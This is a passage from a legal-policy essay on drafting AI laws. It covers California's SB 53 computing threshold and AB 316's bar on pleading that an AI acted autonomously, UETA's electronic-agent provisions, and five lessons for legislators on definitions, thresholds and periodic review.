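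SB 53 would still apply to some developers of such models. A developer that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer, and the law's whistleblower protections cover its staff. But the duties to publish information about new models and report incidents concern frontier models, so a developer might have no duty under SB 53 to report a serious incident caused by a more efficient model. Outsiders may also be unable to tell which models the law covers, because developers do not always disclose how much computing they used.

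A threshold based on capabilities would fit the law's purpose more closely. A legislature could cover any model that can carry out a serious cyberattack without help, however it was trained. But a developer might not learn that its model qualified until after training it, and experts could disagree about the test. The best argument for the computing threshold is that it gives an early, inexpensive warning. It would do this better if a model below the threshold could also qualify because of its capabilities.

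### California's rule on autonomy as a defence

California's AB 316, also in force since January 2026, has a much simpler rule. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law has no computing threshold and is not limited to a particular kind of model. It defines AI broadly, as a system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can affect its surroundings.

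Under this rule, a Californian airline in Air Canada's position could not avoid a claim by blaming its chatbot as a separate, autonomous actor. But it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care. AB 316 expressly preserves other defences, including those based on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

The rule is narrow. It bars a defendant from pleading that the AI acted autonomously, but the defendant might still make much the same argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did. This limit is sensible, because foreseeability depends on what people could reasonably have known, not on whether the machine had some independence.

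AB 316 does not decide how a developer and a user should share a loss. It also may not apply to contract disputes, because a shop suing for the price of goods is claiming a debt and might not be alleging "harm" in the law's sense. If AB 316 did apply to the coffee order, the buyer could still plead mistake, but she could not avoid the claim by saying that her agent had acted alone.

Because the rule is limited to AI, a company whose program follows fixed instructions might fall outside the definition and try to blame the program. The court in *State Farm v. Bockhorst* rejected a similar argument in 1972, so the company would probably gain nothing. But a rule that covered all automated systems would have avoided the question.

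### Five lessons for drafters

Legislators should normally define what a law covers by function. UETA's definition still works for software its drafters had barely imagined. Utah's act, by contrast, lost its purpose when few people adopted the system it described. The best practical objection is that functional wording can be hard to apply. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) notes that a company can easily tell whether it has installed a required component, but may have to guess which technology will meet a performance standard. This is a particular problem for small companies.

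Some regulations give examples of technologies that qualify. Bennett Moses recommends a similar technique, a general definition with a non-exhaustive list of examples. UETA's drafters used it for security procedures, naming encryption and callbacks. They could have added "including software that learns" to the definition of an electronic agent, so that courts would not need an official comment to know that the drafters had considered such software.

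If a legislature wants a particular person to be responsible for an AI system's actions, it should say so in the statute. UETA's drafters used the comments to set out their theory that an agent is its user's tool, but courts do not have to follow the comments. AB 316 shows that one sentence of enacted text can settle part of the question of who is responsible.

However, an express rule may assign responsibility to the wrong person. UNCITRAL's 1996 test depended on who had programmed a system, so it became less suitable once people began using systems that others had built. Courts can adjust an unwritten rule as they see more cases, which is a good reason for legislators to wait if cases are likely to reach court. But disputes about an AI agent's shopping are often too small to litigate.

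A law on mistakes should also specify whose errors it covers. UETA's error-correction right is ambiguous enough that the Future of Privacy Forum read it as protecting users from errors by their own shopping agents. The drafters could have settled the question either way with a sentence on the buyer's agent.

But the drafters might have decided badly whether to cover errors by a consumer's own agent. In 1999 they had little experience of such agents, and an express exclusion would have prevented courts from extending the right later. Including these errors could have let a buyer pass the cost of her agent's mistake to a shop that had done nothing wrong. The delegates who negotiated the 2024 Model Law knew much more about AI and still made relief for unexpected actions optional. A legislature sometimes has to leave a gap to pass a law at all, but it should do so knowingly.

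Numbers likely to become outdated belong in rules that somebody can update quickly. SB 53's threshold is in the statute, so only the legislature can change it. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, so it can regularly account for more efficient training methods. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

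The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can amend that number without new legislation. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let each consumer set the price above which her shopping agent must ask for confirmation, so the law would not need to fix an amount.

Bennett Moses favours giving such details to agencies because their experts can act faster than a legislature. But a threshold may decide which companies the law covers, which is a political choice, and an agency might raise it under pressure from industry with little public debate. Bennett Moses also relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so Congress would now do better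 to expressly grant agencies the power to change a threshold, and it could set upper and lower limits.

Finally, legislators should set dates for reviewing the law. In E-SIGN, Congress gave the Commerce Department three years to examine whether the act's exceptions, which covered documents such as wills and eviction notices, were still necessary. It did not order a similar review of the provision on electronic agents. A single review in 2003 would have been too early to reveal much about AI agents, so regular reviews would have been more useful.

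Regular reviews could make a uniform act like UETA less uniform. If each state revised its version on its own timetable, businesses would soon face the differences between states that the commissioners had tried to remove. The commissioners could instead conduct a single review and recommend the same amendments to every state, but each legislature would still have to adopt them. Illinois, the last of the 49 states to enact the original text, did so in 2021.
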